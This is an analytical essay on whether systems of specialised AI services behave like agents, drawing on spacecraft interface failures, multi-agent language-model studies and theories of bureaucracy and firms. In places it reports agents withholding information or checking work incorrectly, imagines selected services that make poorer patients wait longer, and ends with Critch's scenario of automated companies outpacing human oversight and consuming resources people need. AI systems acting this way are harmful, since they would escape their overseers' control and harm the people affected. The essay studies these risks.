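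Famous failures help explain how interfaces go wrong, but not how often. Robyn Lutz studied how often in a 1993 paper on the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, which acolyer (2017) summarizes in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*. She examined errors that engineers found during integration and system testing. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo could have had serious or catastrophic effects.

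The most common safety-related errors, 52 percent on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo, were in software that was present but did not do what the requirements called for. The rest were interface faults, missing operations and wrong values for limits, so interface faults made up at most about half. Their share of all software errors may be smaller still, because the sample leaves out the many simple mistakes inside modules that engineers would have found before system testing.

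Lutz linked interface faults overwhelmingly to poor communication between a development team and other teams, rather than within a team. Faults outside the interfaces came mainly from misunderstood requirements. Requirements usually pass from one group to another too, so many of those faults may also stem from poor communication between groups.

Two other studies broadly agree. *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (1991) covered about 700 errors in four commercial products for measurement and control. Two of the four main ways errors arose involved misunderstood specifications for hardware and software interfaces, and the other two involved misunderstandings of what the system or a module was meant to do. In a study of historical errors related to her *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023), the NASA engineer Lorraine Prokop attributes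 40 percent to missing code. Programmers often leave code out because nobody foresaw the situation that would need it, as with the hospital's unmeasured potassium.

### How divided projects succeed

Most spacecraft and airliners are built by many organizations, and most of them work. The NASA *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) compares successful and failed missions, including Mars Global Surveyor and Mars Climate Orbiter. Lockheed Martin built both spacecraft and JPL navigated both. Mars Global Surveyor reached its orbit and returned data for nine years, so this division of work cannot by itself explain the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter.

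JPL staffed the later mission differently. According to NASA, it was the first mission that JPL handed to a team running several missions with hardly any of its developers joining that team. None of its development navigators joined. The operations navigators arrived shortly before launch, had attended neither of the main design reviews and expected the orbiter to resemble Mars Global Surveyor. Their team had no systems engineer, who might have brought together what the different groups knew.

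Lutz's study also supports the usual methods, since testing caught the 209 serious errors it covers. She recommended more informal communication between teams, to "modularize responsibility in a development project without modularizing communication". Her advice usefully limits software engineering's ideal of independent modules. The two inquiries reached similar conclusions. NASA's board wanted a systems engineer for the whole mission, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted clear authority and simple interfaces between partners.

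Interface documents, joint reviews and full simulations are expensive, though. They are coordination costs of the kind in Becker and Murphy's model, and projects tend to cut them when money or time is short. Mars Global Surveyor is fair evidence for dividing work, but any comparison between a collection of specialists and a single system has to include these costs.

### Format and meaning between AI services

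Many AI services exchange data through typed interfaces, where each field has a declared kind, such as a number or a date, and software rejects any message that doesn't fit. Such checks would have caught many of the orbiter's early file errors much sooner, but they would have missed the wrong unit if the field had required only a number.

Programmers can go further and attach units to numbers. In the language F#, for example, the compiler rejects code that adds pounds to newtons. But somebody still has to label the original data correctly. The orbiter's interface document already specified newton-seconds, and a program that labeled pound-force seconds as newton-seconds would have passed the check.

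Differences of meaning are harder to encode as types when the data are words. Suppose one medical service writes "no known allergies" whenever a patient's record has no entry for allergies. A second service takes the phrase to mean that someone asked the patient, who reported none. Both use the standard term, so an inspector who read every message between them would see nothing wrong. This limits what Drexler can expect from oversight at interfaces, because the inspector also needs to know how each service produces and uses the phrase.

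Services built on language models have an advantage over the orbiter's ground program because they can query each other. The second service could query the first about whether anyone had spoken to the patient, and the first could return that the record was empty. But a service has to detect that a phrase is ambiguous before it can send a query, and a language model can easily continue with one plausible reading. Its fluent answer may then hide the misunderstanding. People also continue with mistaken readings. The orbiter's navigators used email to try to resolve the conflicts in their data, and they could have asked the contractor about units at any time.

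Two copies of the same model are more likely to interpret a phrase the same way. That should prevent some misunderstandings, but the copies can also share a mistake, as the three services that checked a prescription did.

CAIS also depends heavily on reuse. A general model that thousands of services share will be used under conditions that its developer never considered, as the Ariane software was. Jézéquel and Meyer's remedy is harder to apply to such a model. An engineer can write down that a number must not exceed 32,767, but nobody can yet list all the conditions under which a language model will summarize a medical record correctly. A supplier may also replace the model behind a service without changing the interface.

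AI services are much cheaper to test together than rockets. A hospital could run thousands of invented patients through the whole chain of services, including patients with missing tests or empty records, and repeat this whenever a supplier changed its model. This would protect well against the misunderstandings its staff had thought of, but it could miss others. The Ariane project also ran many simulations, and they all missed the fault because they used a substitute for the unit that contained it.

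To catch misunderstandings that nobody has thought of, the hospital needs a check that, like the orbiter's own measurements, does not depend on the interface. A nurse who tests a blood sample before giving the potassium will discover the mistake without knowing what either service means by 0.

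## Do teams of AI agents gain from dividing their work?

Keeping a project's parts consistent takes more effort as more people work on it. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of System/360's operating system at IBM, made this point in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The existing staff have to stop and train the newcomers, somebody has to divide the work again, and everybody has more colleagues to keep informed.

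In a group of *n* people, each person can talk to *n* − 1 others. Adding these up counts each pair twice, so the number of possible links is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. A team of 5 has 10 possible links and a team of 20 has 190, so a team 4 times as large has 19 times as many links.

The formula gives the same numbers for AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing the next. But each link may take a different amount of effort. A new copy of a model needs no training and can read a long report in seconds. It still has to learn what the others have done so far, and every message uses tokens that it could use for the work.

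### A comparison of 260 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured these costs in a large controlled experiment. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and arranged each in five ways:

- **Single:** one agent does the whole task.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
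- **Decentralized:** three agents debate the task in rounds.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator, an agent that manages the others, gives work to three agents and combines their results.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator manages the agents, who can also send each other messages.

They tested these arrangements on six benchmarks. Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two were run, so they tested 260 configurations instead of 270. Every arrangement used the same instructions and tools. To keep the computing budgets equal, they let a single agent take more steps than each member of a team.

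| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success | Change with independent team | Change with centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
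| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative to the single agent. Centralized teams raised success on financial research from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, while independent teams lowered it in Minecraft from 56.8 to 17.0 percent. On average across all benchmarks and team designs, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents.

The token budgets may not have been as equal as Kim and colleagues intended. They say that every arrangement used a similar total of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial, but they also report 21.5 successes per 1,000 tokens for centralized teams and 67.7 for single agents. Since the two had almost the same overall success rate, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams' average result looks even worse, because they used more tokens to achieve it.

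### Why teams helped with finance and failed at Minecraft

The biggest difference between these tasks is whether their parts can be done separately. In financial research, one agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effects on operations. A single agent has to do these one after another and often doesn't cover each in enough depth.

Making an object in Minecraft takes a series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved six blocks into place and made the object. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory. The team spent much of its budget on messages about work that didn't need to be delegated.

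Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. Suppose a team solves 18 percent of the tasks a single agent would fail, but fails 22 percent of those the agent would solve. If the agent alone solves 30 tasks out of 100, the team gains 12.6 and loses 6.6, a net gain of 6. If the agent alone solves 80, the team gains 3.6 and loses 17.6, a net loss of 14. With these invented rates, the gains and losses cancel out when the agent alone solves 45.

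In 94 percent of the model-benchmark combinations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the 45 percent threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help. But each configuration ran only 20 tasks from these two benchmarks, so a success rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points. A single agent that scores high by luck will make the teams look worse.

The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weaker than it first appears. In the fitted model, the threshold comes from a term that combines the single agent's score with the number of agents. After accounting for the data coming from only six benchmarks, Kim and colleagues treat this term as a pattern, not a confirmed effect. The single agent's score alone remains significant, but that may mean only that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits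 of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle.

The results fit poorly with another proposed mechanism, that agents sharing a fixed budget may each have too little left to use many tools well. Decentralized teams did 5.6 percent better than single agents on Workbench, which has the most tools (16). Centralized teams did 19.2 percent worse than single agents on Terminal-Bench, which has only two, and Kim and colleagues attribute that loss to the small number of tools.

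Teams also differ in how well they catch mistakes. In logs of what each agent did, errors grew 17.2 times among independent agents and 4.4 times under an orchestrator, relative to a single agent. Nobody compares the work of independent agents, so their mistakes go straight into the final answer. An orchestrator can notice that two reports contradict each other or that an agent has forgotten something established earlier. But more communication doesn't always help. Coordination failures such as misread messages appeared in 12.4 percent of cases in hybrid teams and 1.8 percent in centralized ones.

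The trace measure estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, so these figures do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63.0 percent of tasks overall and single agents on 53.4 percent, so the teams failed 1.18 times as often.

The full statistical model predicts success rates only modestly well, explaining about 37 percent of the variation among configurations held back from the fitting (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler version, which uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so all the measures of coordination together add very little predictive accuracy.

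The full model did pick the best arrangement for 87 percent of the held-out configurations. Its predictions were worse for three newer AI models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which Kim and colleagues tested on web research. It predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, but the best team was always a centralized or decentralized one. The best teams succeeded on 48 to 50 percent of tasks, compared with 45, 36 and 34 percent for the respective single agents. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results overstates the benefit of teamwork, but the gains for the two Gemini models are large enough to suggest that newer models can still benefit from working together.

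### Do teams still win with equal computation?

A team that uses more computation may outperform a single agent for that reason alone. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controls for this by giving single agents and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as who directed a film and then where that person was born.

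With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, single agents answered an average of 41.8 percent of questions correctly, and the teams between 33.3 and 38.8 percent. With 10,000 tokens, single agents got 42.6 percent right and the best kind of team 42.3 percent. Teams did better only with 100 tokens, when the models hardly reasoned. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating teams scored somewhat higher than the single agent on the harder set of questions, but the difference was not statistically clear.

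Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent can read about the question, and *M* a message that one member of a team writes from *C* for another. The theorem says that:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent with *C* could write the same message and then answer as its reader would, so the reader can't be more likely to be right than that agent. If the message leaves out something useful, the reader is less likely to be right.

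The theorem assumes that the single agent makes the best possible use of *C*, but real models can lose track of what matters in a confusing text. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing words at random. With 30 percent of the text replaced, the single agent did better than a team that worked in sequence, but with 70 percent replaced, the team did better. Adding irrelevant sentences was less harmful, and the single agent stayed ahead.

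The theorem also doesn't apply when agents collect different information. Three agents that each read different company filings may together gather more information than one agent with time to read only a few. This is probably why teams did so well at financial research, and why they helped less with questions where every agent started with the same text.

Anthropic described a working system of this kind in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), in which a lead agent plans a search and sends other agents to look in different places at once. Anthropic said the team did 90.2 percent better than a single agent on its internal tests. But it also said that such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about 4 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. As Tran and Kiela point out, Anthropic attributes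 much of the advantage to the extra computation.

The comparison comes from a company that sells tokens, and outsiders can't repeat its internal tests. But a team can be worth its cost even if it does no better than a single agent given the same amount of computation. A single agent may run out of context before it can use four times as many tokens, and several agents searching at once finish sooner. A bank might pay four times as much for a better report on a merger, but not for a better summary of an invoice.

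### How many agents are worth having?

Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents with two Google models. The weaker, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralized teams gained little from having more than five. They also fitted a formula for the total number of turns, *T*, that a team of *n* agents takes:

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

Going from five agents to ten triples the number of turns, while Brooks's formula gives 4.5 times as many possible links. Turns therefore grow faster than the team but more slowly than the links. This fits Becker and Murphy's assumption that the burden of coordination eventually exceeds what an extra specialist adds. However, the estimate of about 157 turns for ten agents is an extrapolation, because the formula for turns was fitted to data from much smaller teams.

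Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of up to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. The number of tokens per agent fell as the team grew, was lowest at about eight agents for most tasks, and then rose.

They call this the optimal number, but tokens per agent is a strange thing to optimize, because the total number of tokens kept rising as agents were added. Suppose a project needs 6,400 tokens however many agents work on it, plus 100 × *n*² for coordination among *n* agents. One agent uses 6,500 tokens. Eight use 12,800, or 1,600 each, the lowest figure per agent for any team size. The team of eight still uses almost twice as many tokens as one agent to build the same application. It would be worth having only if it produced better software or finished sooner, and tokens per agent measures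 neither.

Wu and colleagues also tested a way to limit the number of links. Brooks had suggested organizing programmers like a surgical team, in which one person does the central work and the others support him. In Wu and colleagues' version, a coordinator assigns jobs to agents with particular roles, and those agents communicate directly only when their jobs require it. If one of twenty agents is the coordinator and the others talk only to it, there are 19 links instead of 190.

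On five applications, this design completed 84 percent of the required functions, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, another system in which agents play the roles of a software company. But this design used about four times as many tokens as MetaGPT and took nearly six times as long. The comparison with Claude Code, which served as the single agent, is more informative because both used about 7,400 tokens. The team completed 85.7 percent of the functions and Claude Code 82.0 percent, but the team took about a third longer. With only five applications, a difference of 3.7 points is too small to show that the coordinator helped.

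### How the teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 ways in which teams of agents go wrong, based on a close study of 150 traces. The full collection has more than 1,600 traces from seven systems, including ChatDev.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
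| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Many of these failures also happen in human projects. For example, the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators did not ask the contractor about units. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that agent teams often fail in the same ways as human teams, but that some of these failures may be more common among agents.

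*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples of failure in teams of agents estimating probabilities. In one, agents criticized each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In the other, each agent passed its work to the next, and the later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

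Incorrect checking seems especially important. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to runs with newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking appeared in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 percent. Part of the gap between failed and successful runs is unavoidable, because a check that approves a wrong answer is incorrect by definition. The labels are also uncertain when language models assign them, as they did for the full collection of traces. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models can give different reasons for the same failure.

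In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not remove all these failures, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organization. An experiment in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) supports this. Eight language models were told to maximize the group's revenue and could help each other without penalty. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 percent.

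Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it, which suggests that removing conflicts of interest is not enough to make agents cooperate. Small rewards for sharing helped these models. Explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the results of models that tried to cooperate but did it badly.

### Divided work and divided skill

Most of these studies gave different instructions to copies of one model. One copy might be the programmer and another the tester, but both have the same abilities. Such experiments can show whether it helps to divide the work and give each agent a separate context, but not whether it helps to combine services that are good at different things, which was the original reason for employing specialists.

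This limit matters less if an AI specialist is usually a general model in a particular role, as Drexler accepted in 2023. But a role defined only by a few lines of instructions is very weak specialization. A more specialized medical service, for example, may also have further training, private records and its own tools.

Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed-model teams on web research. Centralized mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralized ones did 2.0 points better. But the models differed mainly in overall strength, so the weaker one brought no special knowledge to make up for its mistakes. *MoCo* (2026) compared many ways of combining language models and found that most beat a model working alone, in 61.0 percent of settings on average. This is more encouraging for combining models, but it doesn't show that specialists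 beat a general model at equal cost.

A better experiment would vary skill and context separately. Suppose researchers train three versions of one general model further, the first on scans, the second on drug interactions and the third on letters to patients. They also train a general version on all the same material, so that the specialists don't win merely by having seen more data. Before combining them, the researchers check that each specialist beats the general version at its own job. The systems then prepare the same hospital discharges in four ways:

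| | Full record available throughout | Separate contexts, linked by messages |
|---|---|---|
| **General model** | One agent does everything | Copies take different roles |
| **Specialist models** | Each specialist receives the full record in turn | Specialists exchange only messages |

Comparing the columns would show the gains and losses from separating contexts, and comparing the rows would show the value of specialized skill. Most studies compare only the two cells in the top row.

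The researchers should compare systems with the same total cost, not the same number of tokens, because a token from a small specialist model is cheaper than one from a large general model. The total should include the cost of training, spread over the number of patients a hospital expects to treat. The researchers would also need some discharges where the jobs are nearly independent and others where a detail in the scan changes which drugs are safe. Doctors who don't know which system prepared a discharge should judge the result.

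The test would be more realistic if the services came from different companies. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2026), Davidson, Fourney and colleagues expect future systems to combine independently developed agents with different information, permissions and tools. They note that few studies test whether such agents can work together without a fixed communication protocol. The researchers could also replace one specialist with an improved version halfway through, without adjusting the others. If discharges improved, that would support Drexler's claim that developers can improve services separately. If the new version was better at its own job but discharges got worse, the hospital would have to retest the whole team after every upgrade.

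## Do organizations made of limited members pursue goals of their own?

AI services could each do their jobs well and still collectively pursue something nobody asked for. Drexler argues in his 2019 report that rational parts need not form a rational whole. He calls an agent rational if its choices are consistent enough to fit a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. He points out that no standard way exists to combine several agents' utility functions, and that rational agents who interact can miss a result they would all prefer. A client can also consult one service without consulting its rivals. He thinks it would be strange to expect such a collection of services to become a single agent.

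Later in the same report, he is more cautious. He accepts that connected services might develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended, that no sharp line separates agents from other systems, and that the question needs further study. He also expects human organizations that use AI services to seek resources and power, even if the services do not.

### When a group has a consistent goal

Suppose the three partners who own a clinic vote on how to spend a surplus.

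| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Scanner | New ward | Higher pay |
| Ben | New ward | Higher pay | Scanner |
| Chloe | Higher pay | Scanner | New ward |

Ana and Chloe prefer the scanner to the ward, Ana and Ben prefer the ward to higher pay, and Ben and Chloe prefer higher pay to the scanner. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. No utility function fits these results, because it would have to assign the scanner a higher number than the ward, the ward a higher number than pay, and pay a higher number than the scanner. The group's preferences are inconsistent even though each partner's own preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

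The cycle gives a lot of power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the partners first choose between the scanner and the ward, and then between the winner and higher pay, they end up with higher pay. If they first choose between the ward and higher pay, they end up with the scanner. A group with no consistent goal may therefore serve the goal of one member, and an orchestrator that decides which proposals to compare would have the same power.

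Groups can also adopt rules that make them consistent, as the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as anything that has goals and a picture of the world, and acts on that picture to reach those goals. Suppose the partners agree to buy the scanner only if it is both safe and affordable.

| Partner | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | Should the clinic buy it? |
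|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each reason for buying the scanner, but a majority also votes against buying it. The partners can avoid this contradiction by voting only on the reasons and letting the conclusion follow. The clinic then buys the scanner, although two of its three owners think it shouldn't. List and Pettit argue that a group with rules like these can be an agent in its own right. Its judgments depend on its members' views but can differ from the majority's view on a particular question.

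This supports Drexler's claim that a system of rational parts need not have a single objective, but it also shows why people might give such a system one. The people who run a hospital don't want its services to contradict each other about a patient, so they will add rules, or an orchestrator, to keep the services' conclusions consistent. Those additions make the collection of services more useful and also more like an agent.

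### The bureau that maximizes its budget

Economists have a well-known model of how an organization's goal can differ from the one it was set up to serve. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget, because salary, power and reputation all tend to grow with it. The bureau's only customer, which Niskanen called its sponsor, is usually a legislature and doesn't know what the work really costs. The bureau offers the sponsor a total amount of work for a total budget, with no price per unit.

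Suppose the sponsor values one more unit of work at 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is the amount it already gets, and each unit costs 60. The efficient amount is 40, because beyond that each unit is worth less than it costs. The total benefit of *Q* units is 100*Q* − *Q*²/2.

| Output | Total benefit | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 40 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 800 |
| 80 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 0 |
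| 100 | 5,000 | 6,000 | −1,000 |

The sponsor will accept any budget up to the total benefit. The bureau wants the largest such budget that still covers its costs, so it produces 80 units for 4,800. That is twice the efficient amount and four times what a profit-seeking monopoly would sell. The last unit costs 60 and is worth only 20 to the sponsor, but the sponsor accepts because it is no worse off than if it bought nothing.

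In this case the bureau needs its entire budget to do the work, so in that sense it wastes no money. Weimer (2013), in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, recalls that this troubled Niskanen, who thought real bureaus were also wasteful. If each unit cost only 40, the bureau would stop at 100 units, where extra work no longer raises the budget, and would have 1,000 more than it needed. Niskanen revised the model in 1975 to give this surplus a larger role. Officials can't keep it as income, so they use it for perks and an easier life, and they have a reason to hide it from the sponsor.

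The model depends heavily on the bureau's power to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, shows that the result can disappear without that power. If the sponsor could buy as many units as it liked at 60 each, it would buy the efficient 40. If units cost 20, the efficient amount would be 80, but a bureau that had to charge a single price would get its largest budget by selling 50 at a price of 50, and so would produce too little. Miller and Moe (1983) similarly argued that a legislature can bargain too, and that budget-maximizing officials need not produce too much when it does.

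The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that senior officials want the largest budget, because a bigger budget mostly benefits junior staff while senior officials have to work to win it. Much of the money may also go straight to other people, as in an agency that pays pensions. He expected senior officials to prefer small units close to political power, with interesting work and little routine management, and to hand the rest of the work to others. In *The bureaucracy as an interest group* (2019), he says that some top officials may supply too much, for example in defense, while others cut budgets too far or let queues build up, as in welfare.

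The evidence for budget maximizing is weak. *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects studies of budgets, public-sector unions and how officials vote, and Weimer calls the record of the model's first two decades mixed. A 1996 survey found that senior American officials wanted more spending on only two of fifteen programs, the environment and foreign aid. Fewer than 10 percent of them wanted to spend more on Social Security, compared with 47 percent of the public, according to Government Executive (2002). The survey is limited evidence, because officials may say one thing in a survey and another in a budget meeting, and few of them ran Social Security.

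*The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* (Dollery and Hamburger, 1995) tests both models by comparing the Australian federal bureaucracy in 1982–83 and 1991–92. Niskanen's model predicts that most bureaus would grow, and Dunleavy's predicts that many small policy units would split off from larger bodies. Total staff fell from about 248,000 to 230,000, and only 15 of the 67 new bureaus fitted Dunleavy's pattern. Niskanen's model got some support. Average staff rose by 17 percent among bureaus that lasted the whole period, excluding the ten largest and ten smallest. Three corporations that replaced two large bureaus also employed 43 percent fewer people, which suggests that the old bureaus had been overstaffed. But the main changes, toward social services and away from defense, matched what one would expect from the Labor governments of the time. Dollery and Hamburger conclude that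 both models overstate the power of officials.

Niskanen's explanation of why bureaucrats want bigger budgets applies to the company that sells an AI service, but not to the service itself, which has no salary or career. Suppose a hospital pays per scan for a service that also recommends follow-up scans. The hospital can't easily tell how many scans its patients need, and the supplier earns more from every extra one. Even without instructing the service to recommend too many scans, the supplier could end up with a version that does so if it kept whichever versions brought in the most revenue. The hospital could protect itself by asking a different company whether each follow-up is necessary, much as Miller and Moe's legislature protects itself by bargaining.

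### Staying alive

An organization usually has to survive to achieve its goals, so one might expect organizations to be hard to close. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, tested this on US federal agencies. Of 175 that existed in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973, so 15 percent had disappeared in fifty years, a lower failure rate than that of businesses.

The political scientist David Lewis later got a very different result. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, he found that 251 of the 426 agencies created since 1946, or 59 percent, had ended by 1997.

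Most of the difference probably comes from which agencies they counted. Kaufman checked which of the agencies that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973, so his survival figure leaves out any that opened and closed between those years. Lewis followed agencies from their creation. This matters because the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency starts, according to *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004).

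Suppose a government creates two agencies a year, one of which closes after five years while the other lasts indefinitely. After thirty years, 35 agencies exist, of which 25 are old and permanent. The other 10 are less than five years old, and 5 of them will close. Kaufman's way of counting would give a closure rate of 14 percent for this government, and Lewis's would give 50 percent.

Their samples differed in other ways, and Kaufman admitted that his was biased. Lewis's figure may overstate how often the work itself stopped, since many of his agencies ended when another body took over their functions. The Council on Economic Policy, for example, began in 1973 and became part of the Economic Policy Board a year later.

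Even the comparison with business is uncertain. Glor (2013) reviewed 21 studies of how often organizations die and found the highest average rate in the American federal government, with private firms second. Glor had expected private firms to have the highest rates.

An agency's long life is also poor evidence that it fought to survive. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to close when different parties controlled different branches of government. Such agencies may survive just because the parties can't agree to close them.

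The better evidence of a drive to survive comes from organizations that lose their original purpose and find another. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, soon known as the March of Dimes, in 1938 to fight polio. It paid for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in 1955. After this success the foundation stayed open, turning to birth defects in 1958 and later adding premature birth. The sociologist David Sills, who studied its volunteers in the 1950s, called this kind of change goal succession.

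The Federal Energy Administration changed its purpose in a similar way. It began as a response to the Arab oil embargo of 1973 and was supposed to last a couple of years. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) complained that the agency had since adopted the much larger goal of making the United States independent of foreign oil. The new Department of Energy absorbed the agency in 1977 and continued much of its work.

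An organization or an AI service can outlast its original purpose without anyone having sinister motives. The March of Dimes had thousands of local chapters and a rare ability to raise money, which would have been lost if it had closed. But the staff and volunteers who decided what it would do next were also the people who would have lost their jobs or their community. A bounded AI service has no such stake in its own survival, and its owner can delete it in seconds, but the people who sell it do have a stake. A hospital may also keep an obsolete service running for years, though nobody wants it to survive, because a dozen other programs depend on it.

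### Firms that look as though they maximize profit

The economist Armen Alchian made a similar point about profit in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). No manager knows enough about the future to maximize profit, as economists usually assume firms do. Alchian argued that economists could still predict a good deal, because firms that lose money disappear whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Soon the only travelers still driving are on that road. An observer might think they had planned their route carefully, and if the gas stations were moved to another road, the observer could predict where the traffic would be.

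This kind of selection can be slow. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one happens to follow a pricing rule that lets it grow by 5 percent a year while the other grows by 2 percent. The faster one has 57 percent of their combined sales after ten years and 81 percent after fifty. Meanwhile, the market may change so that the other rule works better. Selection also favors firms that do better than their rivals, and their profits may still be far below the highest possible.

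In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March found little inside firms that resembled a single goal. They describe a company as a coalition in which sales staff want low prices and full warehouses, factory managers want long runs of the same product, and accountants want as little stock as possible. The company rarely settles these conflicts. It sets a separate target for each demand and deals with whichever problem is most urgent. It also accepts the first option that is good enough, which Herbert Simon named "satisficing." For example, a firm that aims for a 10 percent return and gets 11 will not search for a way to get 15.

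Cyert and March tested their ideas on one department of a large store. They wrote a program that set prices by a few simple rules, such as a standard markup on cost, and it predicted 188 of 197 regular prices to the cent. The program never calculated which price would be most profitable. The rules could still be profitable ones that had survived for the reason Alchian gave, so the result is better evidence about how the store made decisions than about how profitable those decisions were.

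The two theories are compatible because a firm full of internal conflict can survive as long as its rivals are no better, and where competition is weak, it can go on satisficing for decades. Some of the reasons firms fall short of maximizing profit apply less to AI services. Searching for better options takes managers a lot of time, and departments argue partly because the people in them have separate careers. AI makes searching faster, and services that belong to one company have no careers to protect. A company run mostly by AI services might therefore come closer to maximizing profit than human companies do.

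Selection could also be much faster. A company that compares versions of a service every week goes through 520 rounds of selection in ten years. Suppose a chain of clinics uses one service to predict demand, a second to book appointments and a third to write to patients, and each week keeps the combination that earned the most. If poorer patients bring in less money, the chain may end up with a combination that makes them wait longer and writes to them less often. No service would have the goal of avoiding poor patients, and an inspector who examined the services one at a time might find nothing wrong.

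The services would still have somewhat different goals. A developer who trains one service to fill appointments and another to shorten waiting times has built something like the departments Cyert and March describe. This is closer to what Drexler hopes for, but only if the owner does not then adjust both services to improve a single measure such as profit.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

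Alchian's argument explains how a pattern can persist while the firms that follow it come and go. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) applies a similar idea to AI. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result regardless of who carries out which step. Critch gives the example of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anybody who wanders off soon catches up. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

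Critch's main example is a story about companies that automate their management. Companies that leave decisions to software work faster, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, and their boards and governments can no longer follow what they are doing. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live. In a second version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, banks automate to keep up instead of being bypassed, and countries with strict rules relax them to avoid losing business. All three versions end the same way because competition keeps removing whoever is slower.

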